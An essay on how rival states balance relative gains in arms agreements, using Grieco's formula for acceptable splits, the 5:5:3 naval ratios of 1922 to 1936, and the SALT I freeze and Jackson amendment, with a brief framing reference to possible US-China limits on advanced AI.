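# Parity rules, side payments and benefit-sharing in agreements between rivals, from naval treaties to AI limits

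## Why rivals weigh who gains more, and what a balanced agreement must do

Rival states often turn down agreements that would leave both better off, because each fears that the other will gain more. Naval, nuclear, trade and environmental agreements all contain terms meant to address that fear. Some terms set limits, either the same maximum for every party or maximums in a fixed ratio. Others adjust what each party gets, through matched concessions, a side payment (money, access or a concession on another matter) or a standing share of the benefits. The same kinds of terms now appear in proposals for the United States and China to limit the most capable AI systems, where negotiators would have to balance something much harder to measure than battleships.

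If a trade agreement would bring state A 30 billion dollars a year and state B 60 billion, A would gain from signing but may still refuse. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a course page, explains that a government can spend new wealth on schools and hospitals or on weapons, and that power depends on what a state has compared with others. B could spend its extra 30 billion on its army. A state may therefore prefer no trade to very lopsided terms.

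The political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the same two-to-one split in 1979. He argued that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" before they ask whether both will gain. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned that remark into a general argument about why cooperation fails, and later tested it on a set of trade codes. Grieco describes states as "defensive positionalists". Some want to come out on top, but all worry about a rival pulling ahead. This worry is a positional concern, meaning that it is about where an agreement leaves a state relative to its rival rather than what the state itself gains.

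Some of Grieco's evidence comes, surprisingly, from friendly states. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, and dropped its opposition once it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden. Europe's Economic and Monetary Union broke down between 1972 and 1976, apparently because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the benefit. These cases are hard to interpret because Norway had little fear of a Swedish invasion, and an ordinary dispute over fair shares would have looked much the same from outside.

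Between armed rivals the link is more direct. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. The states use arms to deter attack and take territory, but their arms levels also influence how they settle other disputes. A state that falls behind therefore gets worse settlements, even if it never expects to fight. Both states could save money by agreeing to arm less, but they can make such cuts only up to a point that Fearon calls the "war constraint".

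### Grieco's formula and the range of acceptable splits

Grieco put the worry into a formula. Write V for what a state gains from an agreement, W for what its partner gains, and k for how much the state minds a gap between the two. The agreement is then worth

U = V − k(W − V)

If k is zero, the state considers only its own gain. As k grows, a gap in the partner's favour takes more away from the deal's value to the state. Grieco likened k to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which represents how strongly one state believes it must match the other's new weapons. In Grieco's view, k is always above zero, even between allies.

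Grieco left it unclear how U leads to a decision. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) supplied the natural rule that a state accepts if U is above zero, refuses if U is below zero, and is indifferent if U is exactly zero. In the trade example, A's U is 30 − 30k, so A signs if k is below 1 and refuses if k is above 1.

The following arithmetic illustrates how unequal a deal can be before one side walks away. It assumes that both states have the same k, and that they can see the total gain and divide it in any proportion they like, which real negotiators usually cannot do.

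Set the total gain at 1 and let s be one state's share. Then V = s and W = 1 − s, and the formula becomes

U = s − k(1 − 2s) = s(1 + 2k) − k

The state accepts when U is at least zero (counting the coin toss as a yes), which means

s ≥ k/(1 + 2k)

Its partner needs the same minimum out of the remainder, 1 − s. That puts an upper limit on s:

s ≤ 1 − k/(1 + 2k) = (1 + k)/(1 + 2k)

Subtract the lower limit from the upper one and the band of splits that both states accept has width

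1/(1 + 2k)

With k = 1, each state needs at least a third of the total, so any split between 33:67 and 67:33 is acceptable, a range of 33 points. With k = 4, each state needs at least 44 percent, and the range shrinks to 11 points.

An equal split is always acceptable, however large k is, because the gap is zero and U equals V. So fear of relative gains cannot by itself prevent a deal if the parties can divide its benefits freely and see the split clearly. Suppose two governments aim for a 50:50 split but are unsure whether they will achieve it. With k = 1, each can believe that it is getting up to 17 points less than half and still sign. With k = 4, each refuses if it believes the shortfall is 6 points. Each government also relies on its own estimate. If each side's analysts conclude that their own country is getting 43 percent, then at k = 4 both governments refuse, even if the true split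 is equal. The most fearful rivals therefore need the most accurate measurement, but they are also the least likely to show each other their accounts.

If the two states differ in k, the range of acceptable splits shifts in favor of the state with the higher k. A state with k = 4 needs at least 44 percent of the gains and a partner with k = 1 needs at least 33 percent, so the more fearful state's share can fall anywhere from 44 to 67 percent. Each government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its fear.

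Lieshout objects that the formula is less strict than Grieco's verbal rule, which holds that a state will decline an arrangement if its partner gains more, even when the state's own gain is large. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k = 0.7, then U = 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, so the state signs although its partner gets more than twice as much. The objection is correct, but the verbal rule is the formula's limiting case. As k grows without limit, the minimum share k/(1 + 2k) approaches one half. Grieco's verbal rule therefore describes a state with unlimited fear, and most states have less than that.

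Lieshout's stronger objection is that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state may join an alliance even though it resents its ally for gaining more from it, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

The point carries over to arms limits, where the alternative to an agreement is usually a race. The gains in the formula have to be measured from the path the parties would otherwise follow, not from today. Suppose an agreement would leave A 5 better off than today and B 25 better off, while without it A would lose 20 and B would gain 10. B gains more relative to today, but relative to the future without an agreement A gains 25 and B only 15, so B is the one that needs persuading. Rivals seldom agree on what would happen without an agreement.

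### What makes a state more or less sensitive to the gap

The discussion above takes k as given. Much of the academic argument after 1988 was about where k comes from, and the answer matters for treaty design. If k can change, negotiators can make a deal acceptable either by dividing the gains more evenly or by making an uneven split less frightening.

One answer is that the number of states matters. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but that the effect weakens with more than two competitors. If there are only two states, whatever B gains on A is a loss of position for A. But among ten states, A and B can both gain on the other eight, and a state that refuses every slightly unequal bargain falls behind the states that accept them. This is somewhat reassuring for trade negotiators,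 but much less so for the United States and the Soviet Union, or for any pair of powers that care mainly about each other.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead models states that do not start out caring about gaps. They come to care when a gap becomes dangerous, above all when an economic or technical lead would let a rival use force successfully. If fighting is too costly to be worth trying, the same gap matters far less and cooperation becomes easier. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, therefore treats Grieco's formula as true of a particular model at best. The formula may work as shorthand for how a dangerous situation affects a government's choices, in which case k will change when the situation does.

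Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this question in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco criticized. Nothing in the exchange removes the concern about relative gains between two powers, a case on which Snidal and Grieco more or less agree.

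Powell's version is the most useful for anyone drafting a treaty because it identifies a way to lower k, the weight each side gives to a rival's relative gains. An agreement can give each side a long response window, meaning time to answer a rival's sudden advance before that advance becomes decisive. A lead is then harder to turn into force, so k falls and the parties can accept a less equal split or a less exact count. Inspections and early warning can widen the range of acceptable terms without changing how many ships or missiles each side has.

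A third group of scholars thinks the distinction between absolute and relative gains is confused. The teaching essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, which draws on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that when two states divide something they both want, every division is relative because more for one means less for the other. The essay's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which reaffirmed the existing line, so China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. The essay treats any goodwill that followed as a side benefit and still counts the division of the territory as a loss for India.

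This is a fair description of a border, but it is less convincing for an arms race, where both sides can save money at once. They still have to agree on how to divide the savings, and a wider range of acceptable splits leaves them more to bargain over. At k = 1 the range spans 33 points, and either state may hold out for its own end of it.

### Parity and balanced gains

This literature uses "balanced" to describe at least two quite different outcomes. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, Milner (1992) quotes Grieco's later book on the failure of institutions to achieve a "balanced sharing" of gains and costs. She also remarks that what governments themselves perceive as balanced is important and understudied.

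Parity means equality in whatever the agreement counts, such as the number of launchers or the tonnage of warships. Balanced gains leave the parties' relative standing roughly where it was. Parity and balanced gains amount to the same thing when two states start level, but they conflict when one state is ahead.

Suppose the leader holds 100 units and the follower 60, a ratio of 5:3 (about 1.67), and an agreement creates 80 new units to share. An equal split leaves them at 140 and 100, so the leader is still 40 ahead, but the ratio falls to 1.4. To keep the ratio at 5:3, the leader must take 50 and the follower 30, which widens the gap from 40 to 60. The leader can therefore correctly object that an equal split shrinks its proportional lead, and the follower can correctly object that a proportional split leaves it further behind.

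The proportional split gives the follower 37.5 percent. By the formula above, the follower accepts that share only if its k is 1.5 or less. At k = 4, it requires at least 44 percent. A frightened follower may therefore reject a division that leaves everyone's standing unchanged.

Leaders tend to want to preserve the existing ratio because they have already paid for their lead, and moving to parity would give part of it to the rival without compensation. Followers tend to want parity because a treaty that preserves the ratio turns a temporary weakness into a legal obligation. In Fearon's model, the weaker side would then get worse terms in every later dispute. Expectations can reverse these preferences. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it in five years may accept parity now, and a follower that is losing ground may welcome any rule that stops its decline.

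### Five ways to write a limit

Most limits on weapons or other capabilities follow one of five rules. The table applies each rule to rivals that start at 100 and 60.

| Rule | Example | Leader, from 100 | Follower, from 60 | Permitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | 80 each | Cuts 20 | May add 20 | 1:1 |
| Fixed ratio | 5:3, set at 75 and 45 | Cuts 25 | Cuts 15 | 5:3 |
| Freeze | Keep what you have | Stays at 100 | Stays at 60 | 5:3 |
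| Equal percentage cut | 50 percent | Cuts 50 | Cuts 30 | 5:3 |
| Total ban | None | Gives up 100 | Gives up 60 | None left |

The effect of an equal ceiling depends almost entirely on its height. Suppose the leader has 100 units and the follower has 60. A ceiling of 60 would make the leader destroy 40 units while the follower does nothing, whereas a ceiling of 100 would let the follower build 40 more without any cuts by the leader. If the follower cannot afford to build, a ceiling of 80 sets equal limits but still leaves the leader ahead by 80 units to 60, so some leaders will find it easier to sign than it looks.

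A fixed ratio can preserve the existing balance, as in the table, or shift it. For example, a 4:3 ratio with limits of 80 and 60 would require the leader to cut 20 while the follower stayed at 60, a compromise between the present balance and parity. The most famous fixed ratio is the 5:5:3 set for the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in 1922. Fixed ratios are attractive because the parties can later raise or lower the totals without renegotiating their rank. The drawback is that the ranking is explicit and public.

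A freeze is the simplest rule, since nobody has to destroy or build anything. It favours whoever is ahead on the day it takes effect, so the parties argue over the date. Suppose the leader has 100 units and the follower has 60, with 20 more under construction. The follower is held at 80 if the freeze counts those 20, and at 60 if it doesn't.

An equal percentage cut keeps the ratio between two rivals the same but shrinks the gap. If both cut by 50 percent, a leader who was ahead by 40 units is ahead by only 20. This weakens the leader if strength in that field depends on the gap rather than the ratio, and military staffs can disagree for years about which one matters.

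A total ban is a parity rule that sets every side's limit at zero. The leader gives up more, but it may keep the people and factories that put it ahead, and could use them to rebuild faster if the ban collapsed.

The lower the limit, the more a small amount of cheating matters. Suppose the follower hides 10 units. Under a freeze at 100 units for the leader and 60 for the follower, the follower really has 70 and is still well behind. After a 90 percent cut, to 10 and 6, the same 10 hidden units give it 16 against 10 and put it ahead. Under a total ban, they would be the only units in existence. Arms controllers call a secret or sudden advance past agreed limits a breakout.

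## Fixed ratios in the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap much of his own country's fleet. The United States would give up fifteen capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, along with older battleships totalling 227,740 tons. In return Britain would give up 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928 tons, and for at least ten years nobody would start a new capital ship. The British and Japanese totals overstate the sacrifice, because in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) the British total includes old ships already scrapped and the Japanese total includes two battle cruisers not yet laid down.

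Hughes wanted to hold the American, British and Japanese fleets at 5:5:3, a ratio he based on the ships each country already had. The US Navy had preferred to start from American needs. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that American naval experts hoped for 820,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, later remarked that such plans amounted to an increase in armaments. He and Admiral William Pratt came up with the alternative of starting from existing strength, according to Douglas in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*.

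Existing strength has the advantage that outsiders can check it, whereas any government can claim special needs. But negotiators still had to decide how to count unfinished ships. Hughes counted them by the share of work completed, which helped the United States because it had fifteen of them, some more than 80 percent complete. He told his ambassador in Tokyo, in a telegram that the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that on this count Japan's strength was nearer to 50 percent of America's than to 60. Hughes therefore thought three-fifths was generous, but Japan asked for 70 percent.

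The ten-point difference between 60 and 70 percent mattered because naval planners of the time worked on a rule of thumb that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70 percent of the American tonnage, an attacking American fleet would have 1.43 times Japan's strength, which was too little. At 60 percent it would have 1.67 times, which might be enough. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the American navy had reached much the same assessment and wanted its 40 percent margin for that reason.

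### The ceilings

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives these limits:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share, with the US at 5 | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
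| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The building holiday ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, but Britain could build two ships during it, and France and Italy could lay down some new tonnage from 1927.

The capital-ship ceilings applied to replacements, so the fleets would reach the 5:5:3 ratio only as old ships were replaced. Until then, each country kept a list of named ships. Once the agreed changes to those lists were complete, the United States would have 525,850 tons, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320, which was 57 percent of the American tonnage and 54 percent of the British. American officers complained that the United States would not reach its promised parity with Britain until the 1930s.

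France and Italy received much lower ratios than the other three powers. France asked for 3.5, and Italy insisted on equality with France. After Hughes appealed personally to the French premier, Aristide Briand, France accepted 1.67 for capital ships but refused to let the ratio cover submarines or smaller surface ships. Italy did fairly well, because the treaty entitled it to the same tonnage as France, although its retained fleet came to 182,800 metric tons against France's 221,170.

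### What made three-fifths acceptable to Japan

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour in December 1921 that he did not know how to justify 60 percent to his people. He warned that the concession would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people" unless he could satisfy them, and asked the other two for suggestions. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting at which an American diplomat read out the minutes of that conversation.

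Kato Tomosaburo objected to scrapping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed as unfinished. He said it had already steamed 500 miles under its own power and had entered service two days earlier. Japan kept the ship and gave up an older one, the *Settsu*. To restore the balance, the United States completed two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain got permission to build two new ones. Both countries scrapped older ships in exchange. Letting Japan keep one modern battleship therefore added four modern ones to the other two fleets. This is a general problem with fixed ratios, because an exception for one party changes what the others are entitled to.

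Fortifications mattered more. Kato Tomosaburo said news of American building on Pacific islands alarmed the Japanese public, and he asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would accept the same freeze for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Oshima. Hughes first answered that Americans would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested instead that if either country fortified a Pacific island, the other could cancel the whole naval agreement. Later he said he might accept a freeze, but only if Japan accepted the naval ratio and a four-power treaty on consultation in the Pacific.

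Under Article XIX of the final treaty, the three powers froze bases and fortifications on many islands, including the Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians, Hong Kong, Formosa and the Kuriles. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or the main islands of Japan.

The freeze bound all three countries, but it helped Japan most because its home dockyards were already in the western Pacific. If two in every five American capital ships were in the Atlantic, under repair or still on their way, the rest would only match the Japanese fleet, and they would have no first-class base in the region. Britain's position was worse. Matching Japan's 315,000 tons in Asia would leave it 210,000 tons at home, only slightly more than the French allowance. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its lower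 ratio.

Captain Dudley Knox, an American naval officer, complained in 1922 that his country could no longer defend the Philippines and that Japan had given up nothing comparable. He was right about the Philippines, but it is unclear how much the United States lost. Fanning suspects that Hughes and President Warren Harding knew voters would never pay to defend the islands. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. The United States gave up an option it probably wasn't going to use, and Japan valued that concession highly.

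Having no treaty would also have been expensive for Japan. Its naval spending had risen from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, and the navy took the largest share of the national budget. Kato Tomosaburo overrode his own officers' protests by pointing to Japan's finances and the need for good relations with Washington. He also saw that limits would shrink the American fleet, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

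By then the Japanese cabinet had taken the decision away from the naval experts. Foreign Minister Uchida told the Privy Council, the emperor's advisers, that the ratio should form part of a wider Pacific settlement and that Japan must not become isolated. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reports that the councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70 percent, and that they did not discuss it.

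### Cruisers and the failure at Geneva

Hughes had wanted to apply 5:5:3 to almost the whole fleet. His plan allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons each of submarines. Japan would have had 270,000 and 54,000 tons. France then declared that 90,000 tons was the least any navy wanting submarines could accept. Britain offered to scrap all its submarines if everyone else did the same, but nobody agreed. Britain refused to limit cruisers and destroyers because they were its main defence against submarines. The treaty limited warships not covered by the ratio to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number.

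Navies soon built up to that maximum. Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but the new "treaty cruisers" went to 10,000. The treaty was only partly responsible, because American officers had wanted 10,000-ton cruisers since before the conference. They needed ships that could sail long distances between the few American bases in the Pacific, and the freeze on fortifications ensured there would be no more. France and Japan, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, used the unlimited classes for a different reason, to make up for their inferiority in capital ships.

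The powers also put some of their spare shipbuilding effort into aircraft carriers. Each could convert two surplus capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. According to a U.S. Navy history, battleship allowances were nearly full in 1922 but carrier allowances were mostly unused, which left plenty of room to build carriers.

President Calvin Coolidge tried to close the cruiser gap in 1927 by calling a conference at Geneva. It failed, mainly because the United States and Britain could not agree on what equality in cruisers would mean. Britain wanted many cruisers to guard its worldwide trade routes, while the United States wanted large ones with 8-inch guns. If each country were limited to 300,000 tons, it could build thirty cruisers of 10,000 tons or forty of 7,500, and an admiral who wanted one of those fleets would not regard the other as its equal. Hall (1982) judges in *Britain,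 America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* that relations between the two countries reached their lowest point that year.

### The London treaty of 1930

The same powers met again in London in 1930, and this time the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for every major class of warship. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not agree to those limits. The tonnages come from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the totals and percentages are calculated from them.

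| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70 |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

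To settle the cruiser dispute that had caused the Geneva conference to fail, the negotiators set a rate for exchanging heavy cruisers for light ones. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it gave up all three, it would have 338,998 tons of cruisers, against 339,000 for Britain. American officials had also been working on a more ambitious "yardstick" formula for comparing cruisers.

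That is about as close to equality as a treaty can get, but many American admirals denied that it was parity. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarizes their evidence. Four witnesses, including Navy Secretary Charles Adams and Admiral Pratt, thought the treaty gave the United States parity with Britain by the end of 1936, while nine thought it did not. Rear Admiral Hough objected that the United States could match the British tonnage only by building ships it did not want.

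Japan had again asked for 70 percent, and it got that share across all these classes combined. The treaty gave it only 60 percent in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to build its own slowly. The Americans would have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, and could complete the sixteenth in 1936, the seventeenth in 1937 and the eighteenth in 1938. Japan would have 72 percent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage when the United States had fifteen ships, and about 68 percent when it had sixteen, at the end of 1936, when the treaty expired. Adams told the senators that the delay was a compromise with Japan. It let each government tell its own public something true, which is useful when a disagreement is partly about appearances.

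The limits covered only three navies, so Britain, for example, could hardly promise to stay within them regardless of what France and Italy built. Article 21, usually called the escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits if it believed that building by an outside power had materially affected its security. It first had to notify the other two parties and state how many extra ships it needed and why. The other two could then increase the same class of ship in proportion. The clause therefore protected the ratio but not the totals, and each party decided for itself whether its security was affected.

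### Germany at 35 percent

In June 1935 Britain accepted a German offer to limit Germany's navy to 35 percent of the combined fleets of the British Commonwealth. The peace treaty of 1919 had restricted Germany to a small navy with no battleship over 10,000 tons, so the new limit allowed it to expand.

The terms, printed in NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), differed from those of the earlier treaties. If no general treaty capped the British fleet, the 35 percent would apply to Britain's actual tonnage, so every 100 tons Britain added would entitle Germany to 35 more. Germany promised to respect the ratio however much other countries built. If their building badly upset the general balance, Germany could only ask Britain to review the situation. Germany had a right to equality in submarines, but it agreed not to exceed 45 percent without first giving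 notice and discussing the matter.

Both governments called the Anglo-German Naval Agreement permanent, but Germany denounced it in April 1939. Germany's memorandum described the ratio as a voluntary offer that had always depended on a friendly British policy (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied by quoting the 1935 notes (WW2DB, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*). Britain had the stronger argument about the text, but this made no practical difference.

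### Second rank in writing

Many Japanese resented the ratio from the start. Fanning quotes a British ambassador's impression that they saw the Washington Conference as "a secret coalition between Great Britain and the United States". The conference also split the Japanese navy into supporters and opponents of the treaties. In 1924 the US Congress passed an immigration law that excluded Japanese, which made it harder to treat the unequal ratio as a technical matter.

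The opponents gained ground in 1930. Admiral Kato Kanji, who had been a naval adviser at Washington and now headed the naval staff, took his case to the prime minister. According to a Japanese newspaper report relayed in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, he acknowledged that the two sides virtually agreed on the overall ratio for the smaller ships. He objected to the 60 percent ratio in heavy cruisers and to a ban on new submarines before 1936. The final treaty partly met both objections, through the American delays and a clause that let Japan start 19,200 tons of replacement submarines early, but the dispute in Japan continued. Fanning links the London compromise to the assassination of the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, and the fall of the last liberal cabinet before 1945.

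In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. At the next London conference it demanded a "common upper limit", one ceiling for all the major navies. This would have removed the insult, but it would also have shifted the balance of power, because the United States and Britain had to divide their ships between oceans and Japan did not. A Japanese fleet of equal size would have been far stronger than either of theirs in Asian waters. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the text signed in London that year, lists only the United States, France and Britain as parties. The limits were already under strain in Europe, where Italy, France and Germany had all begun new battleships by 1935 (Naval Gazing, 2019).

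Japan also lost the fortification freeze. Britain suggested renewing Article XIX as a separate agreement, but American officials refused at the meeting that Pell recorded. The diplomat Norman Davis said that the freeze had been one link in a chain that Japan had already broken in several places. He thought the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for political stability, which it had not received.

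Britain reacted very differently to losing rank. After ruling the seas for a century, it had to share first place with the United States from 1922. Hall argues that the word "parity" let Britain hand over naval supremacy gracefully, with little friction or notice. Britain gave up real power under a flattering label, whereas Japan was embarrassed by its lower ratio despite its strong position in its own region. Grieco's formula weighs only what each side gains, so it omits the prestige attached to a ratio. A government may reject a ratio that leaves it perfectly safe because its public would find the ratio humiliating.

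### Whether the ratios failed

Costlow draws mostly discouraging lessons from the Washington Conference. He argues that arms control usually shifts competition into areas the agreement doesn't cover, that it does not necessarily improve political relations, and that it can discourage steps needed for deterrence. The cruiser race supports the first point and Davis's complaint supports the second. The third depends on whether the United States would have fortified Guam and the Philippines without a treaty, and the evidence suggests that it wouldn't have. Hall's criticism is narrower. He thinks the system was vulnerable because it left out some important regions and some important types of weapon.

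Battleships are the best evidence that a fixed ratio can hold. The three leading navies abandoned very large building programmes in 1922, and the ratio between their battle fleets lasted until Japan withdrew. That was a fairly long time for a limit on what was then widely considered the decisive weapon.

The ratio also favored Japan. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, says that when the talks began, Japan had capital ships equal to 55 percent of America's and a GDP equal to 18 percent of America's. These figures are rough, but if they are close to right, a fleet in proportion to Japan's economy would have been less than a third the size of the one it was allowed. The ratio reflected the ships Japan had already paid for but not the ships the United States could have built.

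This argument assumes that the Americans would have built the ships, which is uncertain. Fanning thinks that Hughes's alternative to a treaty was to gamble on Congress paying for a building programme, and that Hughes knew the public would not support large spending on arms. An isolationist Congress might have let Japan catch up without getting anything in return. But Japan could not count on that in 1921, when fifteen American capital ships were under construction.

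Both Katos thought the United States could build warships almost without limit once it started, but they drew opposite conclusions. Kato Kanji believed that war was inevitable, so Japan needed as many ships as possible before it began. Kato Tomosaburo thought only a treaty could stop the Americans from building. Kato Kanji's argument was reasonable if war was certain, since a peacetime ratio would not restrain American shipyards after the fighting began. But leaving the treaties did not solve that problem, because Japan could not keep up once the limits were gone. By 1945 the American fleet was many times the size of Japan's.

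## Equal ceilings in the strategic arms treaties

The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear missiles set unequal limits, with the higher ones on the Soviet side. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). This Interim Agreement had a term of five years and froze launchers, which are the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits:

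| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Either side could add submarine tubes only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The Soviet total therefore stayed 38 percent higher than the American one, at 2,358 launchers to 1,710.

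An Aerospace Corporation account (2021) describes the agreement as essentially a temporary measure to give the two countries time for further talks. The freeze covered launchers under construction as well as finished ones, which suited the Soviet Union because it was still building quickly and the United States was not.

Nixon's officials said that American advantages outside the agreement made up for the difference. A press comment reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) lists multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and better technology. Bombers alone closed about half the gap. Planning figures in the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, put the totals with bombers included at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. Subtracting the missiles leaves nearly 500 long-range bombers for the Americans and about 140 for the Soviets.

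The United States also had roughly twice as many warheads, partly because it had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology known as MIRV. American aircraft in Europe and submarines using ports in Scotland and Spain could strike the Soviet Union from nearby, and Britain and France had nuclear forces of their own. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases or nuclear-armed allies near the United States.

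### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured high defence spending, complained that the agreement left American missiles with a quarter of the Soviet payload and let the Soviets go on building submarines until they had far more than the United States.

In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called the payload complaint absurd. He wanted critics to compare the agreement with what would happen without one. The Soviet lead would have kept growing, and the Soviets could have built some 25 more submarines than the agreement allowed. The agreement stopped no American plans. Kissinger asked whether Jackson had any programme that had a chance of getting through Congress and would have changed the numbers within five years.

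This was a good answer, since the realistic alternative was a race in launchers that the United States was losing. Jackson made little effort to defeat the agreement, and only two senators voted against the Moscow accords. Instead, he set a condition for the next agreement with an amendment asking the president to seek a treaty that would not hold American long-range forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed it by 56 to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

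The amendment was only a request, but 34 senators can block a treaty and Jackson had just won 56 votes. The administration took him seriously enough to let him choose General Edward Rowny to represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

Jackson's definition of equality changed over the summer. *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, collects Jackson's statements. On 3 August Jackson asked what was wrong with having the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers with an allowance for throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. By 7 September he was including long-range bombers, which would have cut the Soviet lead from 648 to about 300. Krepon thinks the amendment was meant to be almost impossible to oppose and to give Jackson a standard for judging any agreement the negotiators reached.

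Jackson had the simpler argument, because anyone could compare 1,054 American ICBM launchers with 1,618 Soviet ones. To see why the two forces were roughly even, voters had to know about bombers, warheads per missile, accuracy and American submarines' use of Scottish ports, and then trust someone's judgment of how many launchers these offset. Japanese governments had faced a similar difficulty with their 60 percent naval ratio.

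There was also good reason to distrust the offsets, because the Soviet advantage was written into the agreement and nobody had promised that the offsets would last. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson told the Senate. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), written by opponents of the next treaty, shows how quickly some of the offsets eroded. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger in volume than the missile it replaced, and three of the four new Soviet land-based missiles had MIRVs. The American compensation depended on future budgets. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had assured senators that deterrence would hold if three new weapons programmes went ahead, but by 1977 President Jimmy Carter had cancelled one of them, the B-1 bomber, and only the Trident submarine was still viable.

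### What each side dropped at Vladivostok

Talks on a longer-lasting treaty, SALT II, opened in Geneva in November 1972. The United States now wanted equal totals of missiles and bombers, with each side free to choose its own mix.

American officials considered three levels for the ceiling. Kissinger thought the Soviet level of 2,500 would be easiest to negotiate, but he doubted that Congress would pay to build up to it. He also doubted that the Soviets would accept the American level of 2,200, because they would have to make cuts while the United States gave up nothing. A ceiling of about 1,500 would have required large cuts on both sides, and it needed more study.

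Kissinger had not entirely given up on unequal limits. At breakfast on 30 August 1974 he asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger whether the Soviets could have more launchers in total if the United States could have more with MIRVs. Schlesinger said MIRVs were "a lot of crap" unless the missiles carrying them were accurate and powerful.

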